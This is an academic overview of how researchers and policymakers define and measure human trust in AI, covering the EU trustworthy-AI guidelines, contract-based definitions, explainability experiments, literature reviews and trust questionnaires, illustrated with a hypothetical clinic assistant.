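Human-factors researchers had asked whether an operator's trust suited the machine, but European policymakers started with the machine itself. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people from universities, industry and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI, which presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission, 2019) the following April. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements that a system should meet. The last column of this table suggests what each requirement could mean for the clinic's assistant, and is partly based on a table of evidence for health AI in *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*.

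| Requirement | What the expert group asks for | What the clinic might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and oversee the system | A way for a nurse to overrule its advice |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reproducible results and a fallback plan | Stress tests, and a rule for passing doubtful cases to a nurse |
| Privacy and data governance | Protection of data, and control over its quality and who can see it | An assessment of the risks to patients' data |
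| Transparency | Traceable decisions, suitable explanations, and notice that users are dealing with AI | A notice of what the assistant is for and what it does badly |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias, and access for people with disabilities | Accuracy figures for different groups of patients |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Benefits for people now and in future, and sustainability | An estimate of its energy use |
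| Accountability | Audits, and redress when something goes wrong | A complaints procedure |

A patient would probably see the notice and might find the complaints procedure. She would never see the stress tests, so they could affect her opinion only if somebody told her about them or the answers improved in a way she could recognise.

In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, or ALTAI, which organisations complete about their own systems. According to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, it has 63 questions, and answering them properly takes more than a yes or no. For example, a designer has to justify choosing one safeguard over another. The online version draws a chart of how well the organisation thinks its system meets each requirement. In its instructions, *How to complete ALTAI*, the group says it does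 not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements.

An organisation can complete the list without finding out whether users trust the system. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team with business and technical backgrounds filled it in for an industrial system and reported the result as "AI trustworthiness", although the score did not depend on whether the system's users trusted it. The system did best on privacy and data governance, and less well on human agency.

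### How European documents use the words

The expert group expected users' trust to follow from trustworthiness. On the ALTAI website, it describes a trustworthy approach as the foundation on which people can trust that AI is lawful, ethical and robust, but it doesn't explain there how a patient would know that this approach had been taken. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) criticizes the guidelines for containing virtually no discussion of how the people who must trust AI understand trust.

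The guidelines contain one definition of trust, which the expert group took from a 2018 article by Siau and Wang. It defines trust as a set of beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, or a willingness to depend on someone in a risky situation, or both. McKnight's group had described shoppers' trust in online sellers in much the same terms. The expert group therefore defined trust as something in the user's mind but wrote requirements for the system, with very little to connect the two.

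Separating trustworthiness from trust matters because, if regulators required AI to be *trusted*, a company could comply by advertising. Hasselbalch, who belonged to the expert group, and Søe point out that people may trust a developer simply because it is good at public relations, and that people trusted Facebook with their data.

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, continues the expert group's usage. Its first article lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes, but legislators defined neither trust nor trustworthiness. Article 14 comes closest to addressing the user's own judgement. It requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for the people overseeing them to remain aware that they may rely on the output automatically or too much, which in human-factors terms is a precaution against misuse. The legislators therefore hoped that trustworthy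 systems would attract more users, but worried that some users would accept the output too readily. A clinic would need to know whether its patients use a system too little or rely on it too much before deciding to encourage or warn them.

### Trust as the belief that a contract will hold

Many machine-learning researchers justified work on *explainable AI*, which tries to show why a system produced an output, by saying that it would increase trust. Few of them defined trust either. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) proposed a definition that researchers could test.

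They start with *vulnerability*. A person can trust an AI system only if using it could lead to something bad, and she recognises both that this is possible and that it would be bad. For example, a loan officer who uses a wrong AI credit score could approve a loan that ends in default, but if she believed that scores were never wrong, her reliance on them wouldn't count as trust. By this standard, an experiment that asks people whether they trust an AI's answers to trivial questions doesn't measure trust.

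The purpose of trusting is *anticipation*. The loan officer wants to predict how the system will behave when something is at stake. A system behaves in many ways, so Jacovi and colleagues ask which behavior she wants to anticipate. They start with the obvious candidate, whether its answers are correct.

In their example, adapted to the clinic, the assistant tells patients whether a complaint can wait. It is right about 80 of 100 skin complaints and 20 of 100 stomach complaints, so overall it does no better than a coin toss. A patient who knows only its overall accuracy has no reason to trust it, but one who knows the pattern can give its advice some weight when she has a rash and ignore it when she has stomach pain. The assistant's accuracy is the same whether or not the patient knows the pattern. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on the user having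 access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This is close to what Lee and See call resolution.

Correctness is only one *contract* that a user might expect a system to keep. A contract can be explicit or implicit and covers a particular behaviour in a particular context. A patient might trust the assistant to keep her records private but not to diagnose her. Jacovi and colleagues treat each European requirement as a source of possible contracts, and list the kinds of documentation and explanation that could support these contracts. They list neither for a fallback plan, accessible design, or making sure people know that they are dealing with a machine.

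Naming the contract matters because people want different things from the same system. Wood describes a lethal drone that an army might find highly trustworthy in a conventional war, but peacekeepers would not. Another weapon might strike less reliably because its designers had added safeguards for civilians. A single trustworthiness score would hide that this weapon is worse at fulfilling a contract to strike reliably but better at fulfilling one to protect civilians.

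With contracts in place, Jacovi and colleagues can state their definitions:

- A system is *trustworthy* to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.
- A person *trusts* the system to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in this sense and accepts vulnerability to its actions.
- Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

The second definition combines a judgement of the trustee with a willingness to be vulnerable, which Mayer and colleagues kept separate. The third excludes trust that is well calibrated only by luck, like that of the patient whose trust is based on the clinic's logo.

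### A polished interface on a poor model

Jacovi and colleagues make the same point using the example of a graphical interface. A company with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two often occur together. But polishing the interface doesn't improve the model's predictions, so trust based on the interface is unwarranted.

They propose a test in which researchers measure trust, change how good the model really is (for example, by handicapping it), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

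Suppose the clinic gave four groups of patients different versions of its assistant and asked them to rate their trust out of 10. These figures are invented:

| | Good model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Polished interface | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Plain interface | 5.8 | 5.5 |

The interface adds 2.1 points and the better model adds 0.3. A manager who saw only the score of 7.6 would conclude that patients trusted the assistant, and might never learn that its model was poor. If her only goal were to raise the score, she would do better to spend the budget on interface designers.

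Real results can look like this. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case, described by Ghassemi and others, in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool but not significantly more accurate. Participants in *When Should I Trust This?* rated right and wrong chatbot answers as almost equally accurate, so they would probably have produced a similar table.

The test is more useful than the formal definition behind it, which counts trust as warranted if changing the system's capability could, in theory, change the trust. Almost any trust would qualify, because even the patient who likes the logo would presumably stop trusting an assistant that answered in gibberish. The clinic needs to know whether trust falls when the model gets worse in ways that are medically serious and hard to see, such as quoting adult doses for children. The test also needs to be long enough for patients to notice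 such faults. If that takes months, an afternoon's trial will show very little warranted trust, even if patients' trust might have fallen later.

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust in a trustworthy system. *Intrinsic trust* comes from seeing how the system reaches its decisions and finding the process sensible, as someone might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. *Extrinsic trust* comes from evidence of results, as with a doctor who has a long record of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, that evidence could be an expert's opinion, the system's performance in real use or its score on a set of test questions.

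Extrinsic trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. Ideally, only a system capable of keeping the contract could pass. ALTAI falls well short of this, because organisations assess themselves and nobody vouches for the result. If the clinic announced that it had completed the list, its patients would learn that somebody had thought about safety, but little about whether the assistant gets doses right.

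### Do explanations increase trust?

Explanations are supposed to work by the intrinsic route, and researchers have studied them a great deal. In *Trust in AI*, Afroogh, Akbari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 329 papers and put 53 under explainability, transparency or interpretability, more than under any other theme. They put 20 under privacy and nine under fairness.

According to Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the user understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches her idea of how to decide well. A patient who doesn't know how doctors choose between two blood-pressure medicines has nothing to compare the assistant's reasoning with, so even a very simple explanation wouldn't give her intrinsic trust.

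Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretability increases trust as mixed. Atf and Lewis (2025) combined data from 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* and found a statistically significant but moderate positive correlation, so explanations probably raise trust somewhat on average. But the correlation doesn't show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it.

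*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) came closer to answering that question with a series of preregistered experiments on 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The models were functionally identical, but the experiment varied whether participants saw one with two inputs or eight, and whether they could see how it calculated its prediction.

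People who saw a transparent model with two inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Participants with a transparent model were also less able to notice and correct its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In Jacovi and colleagues' terms, an explanation can help people anticipate what a model will do while making it harder to see when it breaks the contract. The experimenters measured reliance, meaning whether people followed the predictions, so the results don't rule out a change in attitude.

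Results may also differ because researchers use the same word for different things. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) lists studies in which "transparency" meant showing people the model's internal coefficients, its overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer or charts of its data. Telling a patient that the assistant is right 90% of the time helps them in a very different way from showing them a list of coefficients.

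Kim and colleagues also interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a free app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings. These users considered the app trustworthy and said they trusted it, but they checked its identifications before accepting them. The interviewers asked whether they would use it to help a vet treat a sick bird or to win money on a game show, and users sometimes decided against it when the stakes were high. So people may trust a system for its good qualities and still not rely on it unconditionally. The users' knowledge of birds helped them judge the app, but patients usually can't check a diagnosis in the same way.

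### Trust in the people around the system

In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) concluded that other people influence trust in AI more strongly than the system's features do. They interviewed seven practitioners who develop or manage AI for high-risk decisions, and seven people who had been subject to such decisions, five of them as job applicants. Researchers who study explanations, by contrast, assume that the system's features are the main thing to get right.

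The interviewees described several ways this happens. Users may trust a system because they know the team behind it, and one practitioner said this trust can exist before the system does. Users also listen to other users. People subject to a decision care about who is using the AI, and one job applicant thought employers should at least disclose that they use it. Another interviewee believed people trusted Tesla's products because they loved Elon Musk's personality, even when the products didn't benefit them.

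Trust based on admiration for a company's leader would do badly in Jacovi and colleagues' test, because handicapping the model wouldn't change that admiration. Trust based on confidence in the development team might do better if users had seen the team find and fix faults.

The interviewees disagreed about the value of explanations. Three practitioners thought that explaining a recommendation would help people judge its quality. A fourth objected that people use planes and cars without knowing how they work. One job applicant said that anyone with enough time to study the explanations would have made the decision without the AI.

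Three practitioners also valued openness about how developers had worked, such as how they had prepared the data. None of the seven decision subjects mentioned this in connection with trust, so developers may be working on a kind of transparency that the people affected don't look for. Certification was more popular, but five decision subjects stressed that its effect depends on who issues the certificate. This fits the failure of the unfamiliar privacy seal on LegalAdvice.com.

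Fourteen interviews can't establish which influences are strongest. Vereschak et al. recruited some participants through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects had a background in computing or engineering. None of the decision subjects had been affected by the systems that the interviewed practitioners built. Both groups also agreed that an AI's performance and errors affect trust, but the researchers chose to focus on their disagreements. It is therefore a plausible hypothesis that people influence trust more than features do, and an experiment could test it by varying both.

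One practitioner went further and said that trustworthiness was less about AI than about the relationship between a person and the organisation that makes the system.

### Can anyone trust an AI?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the European expert group, holds a stronger version of that view. In 2019 he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that robust AI would make an unethical company or government more effective at behaving unethically.

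Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion because AI has no good will and can't respond to a commitment. A patient may feel betrayed if a friend promises to collect her from hospital and doesn't bother to come, but a car that won't start hasn't wronged her, even if it leaves her just as stranded. These philosophers think AI is like the car in this respect, and some think it is dangerous to call reliance on AI "trust".

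Part of the danger is that companies can escape blame. Lewis, Marsh (who devised the 1994 trust formula) and Pitt complain that people who market AI as trustworthy also claim that its creators can't control it once it is sold. The marketers then blame users who don't trust it. A patient who received a wrong dose can't usefully hold the assistant responsible, but she can complain to the clinic.

One could reply that trust needs a commitment but not good will. Jacovi and colleagues took their idea of a contract from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who analysed trust in terms of commitment, and they chose the word "contract" partly because it implies an obligation on the developer. Metzinger could probably accept much of this, since it places the obligation on people. Jacovi and colleagues also restrict their definition to systems that users see as having intentions, and are otherwise content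 to call the relationship reliance.

Wood's position lies in between. He suggests that soldiers and doctors who work with opaque, autonomous systems should at first treat them somewhat like dogs, and think of themselves as handlers. A handler can trust a dog without supposing that it understands promises, and people remain responsible for what happens. Wood accepts that the analogy is imperfect. It is probably weakest on the point that matters most here, because a dog may be fond of its handler, while philosophers who think trust requires good will would say that an AI system has none.

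People still often treat AI as something to trust. Everett and colleagues cite the preprint that contrasted AI with the moon, along with evidence that people apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in computers. In virtual reality, people adjusted their moral judgements to agree with AI avatars, as they do with a group of humans.

Everett and colleagues also note that chatbots have gained a reputation for "lying" when they produce false statements, and that people increasingly judge them on sincerity. A patient who thinks the assistant lied to her may react quite differently from one who thinks it malfunctioned. But if both stop using it, a record of how often patients followed its advice would show the same drop for each.

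## Counting the definitions in research on trust in AI

Many researchers who run experiments on trust in AI don't explain what they mean by trust, unlike the philosophers who deny that anyone can trust an AI. Several teams have reviewed these experiments and counted how many include a definition, how many use a theory, and how many different questionnaires researchers have devised. Their counts partly test the complaint that computing has too many ideas of trust for designers to use.

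### Too many meanings and too many models

In *Challenges and Trends in User Trust Discourse in AI*, Sousa, Cravino and Martins (2023) describe how the meaning of trust varies across research areas. They write from within human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Privacy and security researchers tend to treat trust as preventing the misuse of personal data. Those who study online shops, health services or government websites connect it with risk, reputation and assurances, and those who study social networks see it as something that keeps people interacting. Sousa and colleagues think much of this work reduces trust to one ingredient, such as privacy or credibility. They prefer Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, and think it depends on ethics, the technology, the application, and the characteristics of both the person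 who trusts and the person or thing they trust.

They suggest that these narrow meanings may explain why computer science has an "oversupply" of trust models, each suited to one application. A model might help an online shop win a new customer's trust, they write, but be useless in health care. One of their examples, published twelve years after EigenTrust, is a model for recommending peers in file-sharing networks.

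They also object that most studies concern strangers, and that a typical study covers how to rate a system or person as reliable at a first encounter but not how the relationship changes afterwards.

Sousa and colleagues expect harm because people who build AI systems are rarely experts on trust. These builders have to follow guidelines for trustworthy AI, but the research they might consult contains several incompatible ideas of trust. They may then improve one technical quality, such as security or explainability, and assume that users will respond. But patients who can't see the clinic's security measures at work may think it has none, and a technical explanation may mislead them about how the assistant works. Sousa and colleagues fear that designers will keep producing interactions that lead to further real and perceived breaches of trust.

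### What the argument rests on

The paper draws on about ten years of the team's own work and on three literature reviews, all co-authored by Sousa. One review covered 69 publications on trust and technology and found that the meaning of trust depended on the application. Another covered 51 publications on measuring trust through signals from the body and found few models that could do so accurately and stably in real time. The third covered 23 studies of users' trust in AI. Researchers often summarise their own work in this way, but counts by other teams deserve extra weight as a result.

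The argument also uses the word "model" in different senses. The review of 51 publications covered algorithms that estimate a person's trust while she uses a system, and the file-sharing model computes a score for a peer. Neither explains why people trust, as the theory by Mayer and colleagues does. There could easily be too many algorithms of either kind and still too few good theories.

The objection about first encounters applies only partly to reputation models. These models depend on repeated experience, since the beta score changes with every sale and Marsh's simulated agents adjusted their trust each time they met. But a buyer who looks up a seller's score is mostly using other people's experience, often because she has none of her own. If she returns to the seller ten times, the score will include her ratings but won't show how her attitude has changed.

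Sousa and colleagues also use their own terms inconsistently, which lends some support to their paper's main point. They define trusting as a will to be vulnerable, but also write that trust reflects "an attitude, or observable behaviour". They describe trustworthiness both as a quality of a system and as "a judgment of trust". Anyone building on the paper would have to guess which meaning applies where.

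The paper gives no case in which a muddled idea of trust led to a worse product. The claim that confusion among researchers harms design is plausible, but it has not been demonstrated. The reviews can only test whether the confusion exists and what form it takes.

### How many researchers say what they mean

*A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (Bach, Khan and colleagues, 2022) covers 23 studies. Bach and colleagues searched two databases for empirical work published between 2011 and May 2021. Seven of the studies defined trust, eight discussed the concept without defining it, and eight did neither. Both Sousa and colleagues and Baltes and colleagues give the last figure as nine, which would make 24 studies. They seem to have taken the mistake from the review's discussion section, where Bach and colleagues miscount their own results.

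*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) reviews experiments in which a person makes the final decision after an AI system has made a recommendation. The review narrowed 5,026 search results to 83 papers, of which 22 defined trust.

In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2024) collected 1,156 articles that measured people's trust in AI and closely read 128 of the most cited. They checked whether the articles used a theory of trust, a stricter test than whether they defined the word.

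Software engineering papers defined trust least often. Baltes and colleagues searched 2,670 papers from the field's leading conferences and journals, published from 2022 to 2024. Only 58 mentioned trust in the title or abstract, and three of those defined it.

| Review | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bach and colleagues | 23 studies of users' trust in AI | 7 defined trust |
| Vereschak and colleagues | 83 papers on AI-assisted decisions | 22 defined trust |
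| Baltes and colleagues | 58 software-engineering papers that mention trust | 3 defined trust, 1 used an established model |
| Benk and colleagues | 128 highly cited articles on trust in AI | 56 used no theoretical model of trust, 6 based hypotheses about trust on one |

The software-engineering figure needs some caution, because a paper can mention trust in its abstract without studying it, and trust was only a side topic in at least one of the 58. It can also be unclear what a paper means by trust. One paper on open-source projects defined it first as an "unyielding belief" that a person is truthful and reliable, and then, for its own research, as the community's willingness to rely on a contributor. Belief and willingness would belong at different points in Mayer and colleagues' model.

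To compare fields, Baltes and colleagues took the 50 highest-ranked Google Scholar results from each of six searches and discarded the unsuitable ones. In information systems, only four of 24 research papers used no existing trust model. In human-computer interaction, 11 of 24 didn't explicitly refer to one. Only one of the 13 software-engineering papers cited Mayer and colleagues' definition and built on a related model. Baltes and colleagues conclude that the first two fields usually work from established models, but this is generous to human-computer interaction, where nearly half the papers didn't explicitly refer to one. Google Scholar's ranking is also opaque, and if it favours well-known papers, typical papers in all three fields may use established models even less often.

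Researchers may define trust well and still not stick to their definition. Bach and colleagues report two studies that defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. In one, users had to use certain systems at work and so "had no other choice but to trust" them. In the other, on voice assistants, people who thought AI was inescapable came to trust it because they saw no alternative. But a nurse whose hospital gives her only one records system may use it all day without being willing to depend on it. By the studies' own definitions, some of what they called trust may have been reliance without trust.

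### Few popular definitions, many questionnaires

Researchers who define trust agree more than the complaint about divergent notions suggests. Six of the seven definitions that Bach and colleagues found came from Mayer and colleagues or from Lee and See, though one of the six replaced Lee and See's "attitude" with "belief". In the larger review, ten of the 22 papers that defined trust used Lee and See's definition.

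The remaining 12 papers had ten definitions between them, and these differ more seriously. All 11 definitions in the review treated trust as an attitude, but only three mentioned vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues think vulnerability separates trust from confidence. In their example, a patient with a mild illness who accepts a treatment with no serious side effects is confident in her doctor's suggestion. If the illness is grave and the treatment could hurt her, she has to trust it. Twelve studies in their review gave participants nothing to lose, so on this view they measured confidence rather than trust.

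Citations make researchers seem to agree more than they do. About a quarter of the 1,156 articles cite Lee and See, but Benk and colleagues found that researchers often use famous works like this to supply a definition in the introduction and then never return to them. Among the 128 highly cited articles, 38 added trust to an existing theory, most often one about why people accept technology. Some researchers justified measuring trust only by noting that others measure it. One team based its hypotheses on Lee and See but didn't explain what its results meant for their theory.

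The variety of notions of trust is easiest to see in the questionnaires. Vereschak and colleagues found 21 different questionnaires in 32 papers. In 19 of those papers, the researchers had altered the original questionnaire, and in eight of the 19 they didn't report how. The 128 articles drew their measures from 51 sources, most of which appeared in only one or two articles. In the smallest review, 12 of the 16 studies with surveys used only questions the researchers had written themselves. So researchers who start from the same definition by Lee and See may ask people quite different questions.

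Vereschak and colleagues suggest that there are so many questionnaires because researchers tried to fit them to particular contexts. Theories have also multiplied, though less. Baltes and colleagues mention a review by Gulati, Sousa and others that found 17 theories in 47 studies of trust in technology. Using established models doesn't prevent this, because researchers often adapt them, as 13 of the 25 information-systems papers did.

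These counts are stronger evidence of an oversupply than of its proposed cause. Sousa and colleagues attribute it to divergent ideas of trust, but a researcher can create another questionnaire without having any idea of trust. Missing definitions were more common than competing ones in every review that counted them.

### First encounters or first hours

In 49 of the 83 papers in the larger review, participants had no experience with either the system or the task. But only three of the 55 studies with questionnaires asked about trust just once, before participants used the system. Twenty-two asked afterwards, five asked both before and after, and 19 asked repeatedly during the session. Initial trust as the online-shop researchers used the term, meaning trust before any first-hand experience, is therefore a fairly small part of this work.

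The sessions were short, though. At least 29 of the studies lasted an hour or less, with about 35 minutes of actual use, roughly as long as the students spent in the LegalAdvice.com experiment. Participants in only two studies waited a day or more to learn how their decisions had turned out, a delay that is normal in medicine or lending.

Benk and colleagues add that 88 of the 128 highly cited articles measured trust only once. A single measurement can't show a change in trust, however long the participant has used the system. It would be more accurate to complain that researchers concentrate on the first hour of use.

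### The dispute over remedies

Bach and colleagues think choosing the right definition for each context would be more useful than searching for a better one. They suggest Mayer and colleagues' definition for systems that can seriously affect the user personally, as in health or finance, and Lee and See's for systems with less personal impact, such as complex information systems at work.

This division is hard to defend. Lee and See wrote about automation whose failure could be catastrophic, and the grounding of the Royal Majesty affected its passengers personally. Both definitions require the trustor to be vulnerable, but one treats trust as an attitude and the other as a willingness to act on an attitude. A patient or a nurse can have either. Researchers should therefore choose the definition that fits what they want to measure, whatever the industry.

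Benk and colleagues want context-specific models as well as definitions. They argue that the classic work on automation dealt with operators who kept control of well-defined tasks, whereas AI systems take on many roles, and new kinds appear faster than researchers can study them. They propose replacing "generic overviews" of trust with theories for particular systems and kinds of interaction, then testing how far each theory applies elsewhere.

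Sousa and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, warning that narrow solutions can fail in broader contexts. They call for a concept of trust that covers the user, the organisation, the technology and its ethics together.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sousa and her co-authors include context in the broad notion they propose, and Benk and colleagues want uniform measurement tools for comparing cultures, partly because about 80% of the articles they reviewed came from the Global North. Sousa also co-authored the review that recommends choosing definitions by context. That review calls for a single questionnaire that works across contexts, and names one she helped to develop. A common questionnaire would be hard to combine with definitions that change from study to study, unless every definition included what the questionnaire measures.

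The dispute depends on whether a model built for health chatbots predicts patients' behaviour better than a general one, and none of these papers answers that. Researchers could find out by testing both models on the same patients. If the specialised model did no better, there would be little reason to keep it, but if it did much better, a broad notion of trust would probably be too vague to guide the clinic's designers.

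Others would keep the many definitions but make them explicit. Vereschak and colleagues ask researchers to define trust in every paper and distinguish it from related ideas such as reliance and confidence. Baltes and colleagues go further and recommend starting from an established model, so that researchers state which part of the model they measured. Neither team follows Gollmann's advice to drop the word "trust".

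Tropmann-Frick, Gille and colleagues, in *Rethinking Trust in Responsible AI*, propose treating trust as a "boundary concept", which people from different disciplines can discuss without having to agree on its meaning. Their paper applies this idea in sections by specialists in computer science, sociology, philosophy and law. The sociological section discusses how far a user trusts a chatbot, while the philosophical section says that speaking of trusting AI at all can be misleading, and that people can trust only the humans behind it. Disagreements like this are easier to work with when they are stated openly, but a researcher who wants to combine two experiments still needs to know whether they measured the same thing.

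Stating a meaning once may not be enough either. Vereschak and colleagues first define reliance as following a recommendation and compliance as asking for one, but they swap the two definitions when they discuss measurement. If that can happen in a review that asks for careful terminology, a general promise to be clear won't achieve much.

### Telling useful variety from duplication

A question template from philosophy can help researchers check whether they are studying the same thing. Kearns (2022), in the undergraduate thesis *Contextual Trust*, argues that the question "What does it mean to trust?" is too vague, and replaces it with one that has four blanks to fill in: who trusts, whom they trust, to do what, and in what context. Kearns had been lending a car to a friend who had learned to drive in a suburb, until the friend drove the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco.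 Kearns still trusts him to drive it alone around the neighbourhood but not in the city, although the trustor, trustee and action are the same in both cases.

The form doesn't define "trusts". Kearns thinks trust involves an unquestioning attitude. If so, the birdwatchers who said they trusted the Merlin app but checked its identifications didn't trust it. A researcher therefore also has to state what she recorded as trust.

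Two of the most cited articles on trust in AI, both described by Benk and colleagues, show what can go wrong. In 2016, Ribeiro and others introduced LIME, a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, but didn't define trust. They asked participants questions such as whether they would trust a prediction, or recorded which of several models participants chose. In 2015, Choi and Ji studied why people might adopt self-driving cars. They used statements adapted from research on online shopping to ask participants how far they agreed that an "autonomous vehicle" is dependable and reliable and that they could trust it overall.

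Muir and Moray's experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant makes a better pair with Jieun Lee's repetition of it in Japan.

| | Ribeiro and others | Choi and Ji | Muir and Moray | Jieun Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who trusts? | Participants judging predictions | People asked about self-driving cars | Operators of a simulated plant | Students operating a simulated plant |
| What do they trust? | A particular model or prediction | Autonomous vehicles in general | The plant's automation | The plant's automation |
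| To do what? | Presumably, to predict correctly | Not specified | Control the process | Control the process |
| In what context? | An experiment on explanations | Not specified | Use over repeated trials | Use over repeated trials |
| What counted as trust? | An answer or a choice | Agreement with three statements | Ratings of the automation | Ratings of the automation |

The first two columns share almost nothing except the word "trust". If explanations lead people to choose one of Ribeiro's models more often, a car maker learns nothing from that about whether drivers will find its vehicles dependable. Averaging the two results would be meaningless, and even a contradiction between them would be hard to recognise.

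The studies in the last two columns found different best predictors of initial trust. Because their tasks and ratings were similar, there are few likely explanations for the difference, and another experiment could test them one at a time.

Different definitions are useful when an answer in such a table has to change, as in software development. Baltes and colleagues point out that a programmer who accepts faulty AI-generated code may suffer little herself, because colleagues, users or the company bear the harm later. She may also accept code she doubts because she trusts the team's tests to catch errors. A model made for patients, who usually bear the harm themselves, would leave out both possibilities, so software engineers have reason to adapt it.

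Small changes of wording are harder to justify. One team in the larger review replaced "system" with "decision aid" in an existing questionnaire. The new wording may suit the experiment better, but Vereschak and colleagues warn that even small changes can alter what a questionnaire measures, and the researchers whose changes they examined hadn't checked whether this had happened. Such changes can make studies harder to compare without adding a new idea. Unaltered questionnaires can cause problems too. Benk and colleagues note that the popular questionnaire by Jian and others treats trust and distrust as opposites, while its German translators recommend scoring them separately.

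Researchers who propose a new questionnaire could give it and an old one to the same people. If both rank people in nearly the same order, and their scores change similarly when the system gets better or worse, the new one is a duplicate. Suppose the clinic compared a scale designed for health chatbots with the 2011 questions about functionality, helpfulness and reliability. If only the new scale detected patients' suspicion that the assistant recommends scans for profit, the clinic would have good reason to use it.

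## Measuring user trust in AI: questionnaires, choices and acceptance rates

Researchers usually measure trust in AI by asking people about it or by watching what they do. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts these methods by the part of Mayer and colleagues' model that each one captures. Questionnaires can record a person's general propensity to trust, her judgement of a system's trustworthiness, or trust itself. Behavioural measures record what she does as a result, such as following advice. Only one of the model's six parts is trust, so a researcher can easily measure another part by mistake.

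Another behavioural measure is the *trust game*, like the 1995 experiment in which people could pass money to a stranger. The clinic could give each patient $10 and let her stake any part of it on the assistant's answer to a medical question. She would double her stake if the answer was right and lose it if the answer was wrong.

Two patients might produce these results:

| Measure | What it captures | First patient | Second patient |
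|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, from 1 to 7 | Attitude | 6 | 2 |
| Advice followed | Reliance | 3 times out of 10 | 9 times out of 10 |
| Trust game | Reliance with money at stake | $2 | $8 |

The first patient thinks highly of the assistant, but she asks her sister, who is a doctor, first. She also dislikes gambling. The second patient doubts the assistant but can't get an appointment for three weeks, and she doesn't mind losing the clinic's money. A researcher who used only the questionnaire would conclude that the first patient trusts the assistant more, and one who used either of the other measures would conclude the opposite.

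*Trust in automated vehicles* distinguishes a measure's *reliability*, whether it gives consistent results, from its *validity*, whether it measures what it is supposed to. All three measures could be reliable here, but how often a patient follows advice is not a valid measure of her attitude if it mostly depends on whether she can see a doctor.

### The questionnaire by Jian, Bisantz and Drury

The most popular questionnaire in research on trust in AI dates from 2000, when Jian, Bisantz and Drury devised it for automated systems. According to *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), they took words that people link with trust in machines and used cluster analysis, a statistical method for grouping similar things, to sort them into one group about trust and another about distrust. They drew 12 statements from these groups. The first five are negative, such as "The system is deceptive",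 and the other seven positive, such as "I am confident in the system". People rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely).

Jian and colleagues found correlations of −0.95 to −0.96 between ratings of trust and distrust, where −1 would mean perfect opposites. They concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings into one trust score.

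The way the questionnaire was built may have made trust and distrust look more opposed than they are. People may well treat "trustworthy" and "deceptive" as opposites when judging the words alone, but a patient can find a particular AI assistant reliable and still suspect its motives.

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the questionnaire in a preregistered experiment with 1,485 people in the United States. Each participant watched one video of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. One system did well and the other did badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, while the bad one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good car drove safely through a city, while the bad one approached a crossing and didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in the questionnaire, with the word "system" changed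 to "AI".

Scharowski and colleagues then used *confirmatory factor analysis*. A researcher proposes how many underlying qualities, or factors, lie behind people's answers, works out how the answers should correlate if that is true, and compares this with the real correlations. The comparison gives several measures of fit:

| Measure of fit | Target | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA (error, allowing for the model's complexity) | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
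| SRMR (average gap between predicted and real correlations) | 0.08 or less | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI (improvement on a model with no correlations) | 0.95 or more | 0.887 | 0.952 |

The single-factor model missed all three targets. The two-factor model, which separates trust from distrust, met two of them but fell well short of the first, so it is better than the single-factor model but not good.

The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, which probably overstates how closely they are opposed. Participants mostly trusted the good systems and distrusted the bad ones, and that difference between systems is enough to make the two scores negatively correlated. Among people who watched the same video, the study's averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about −0.46.

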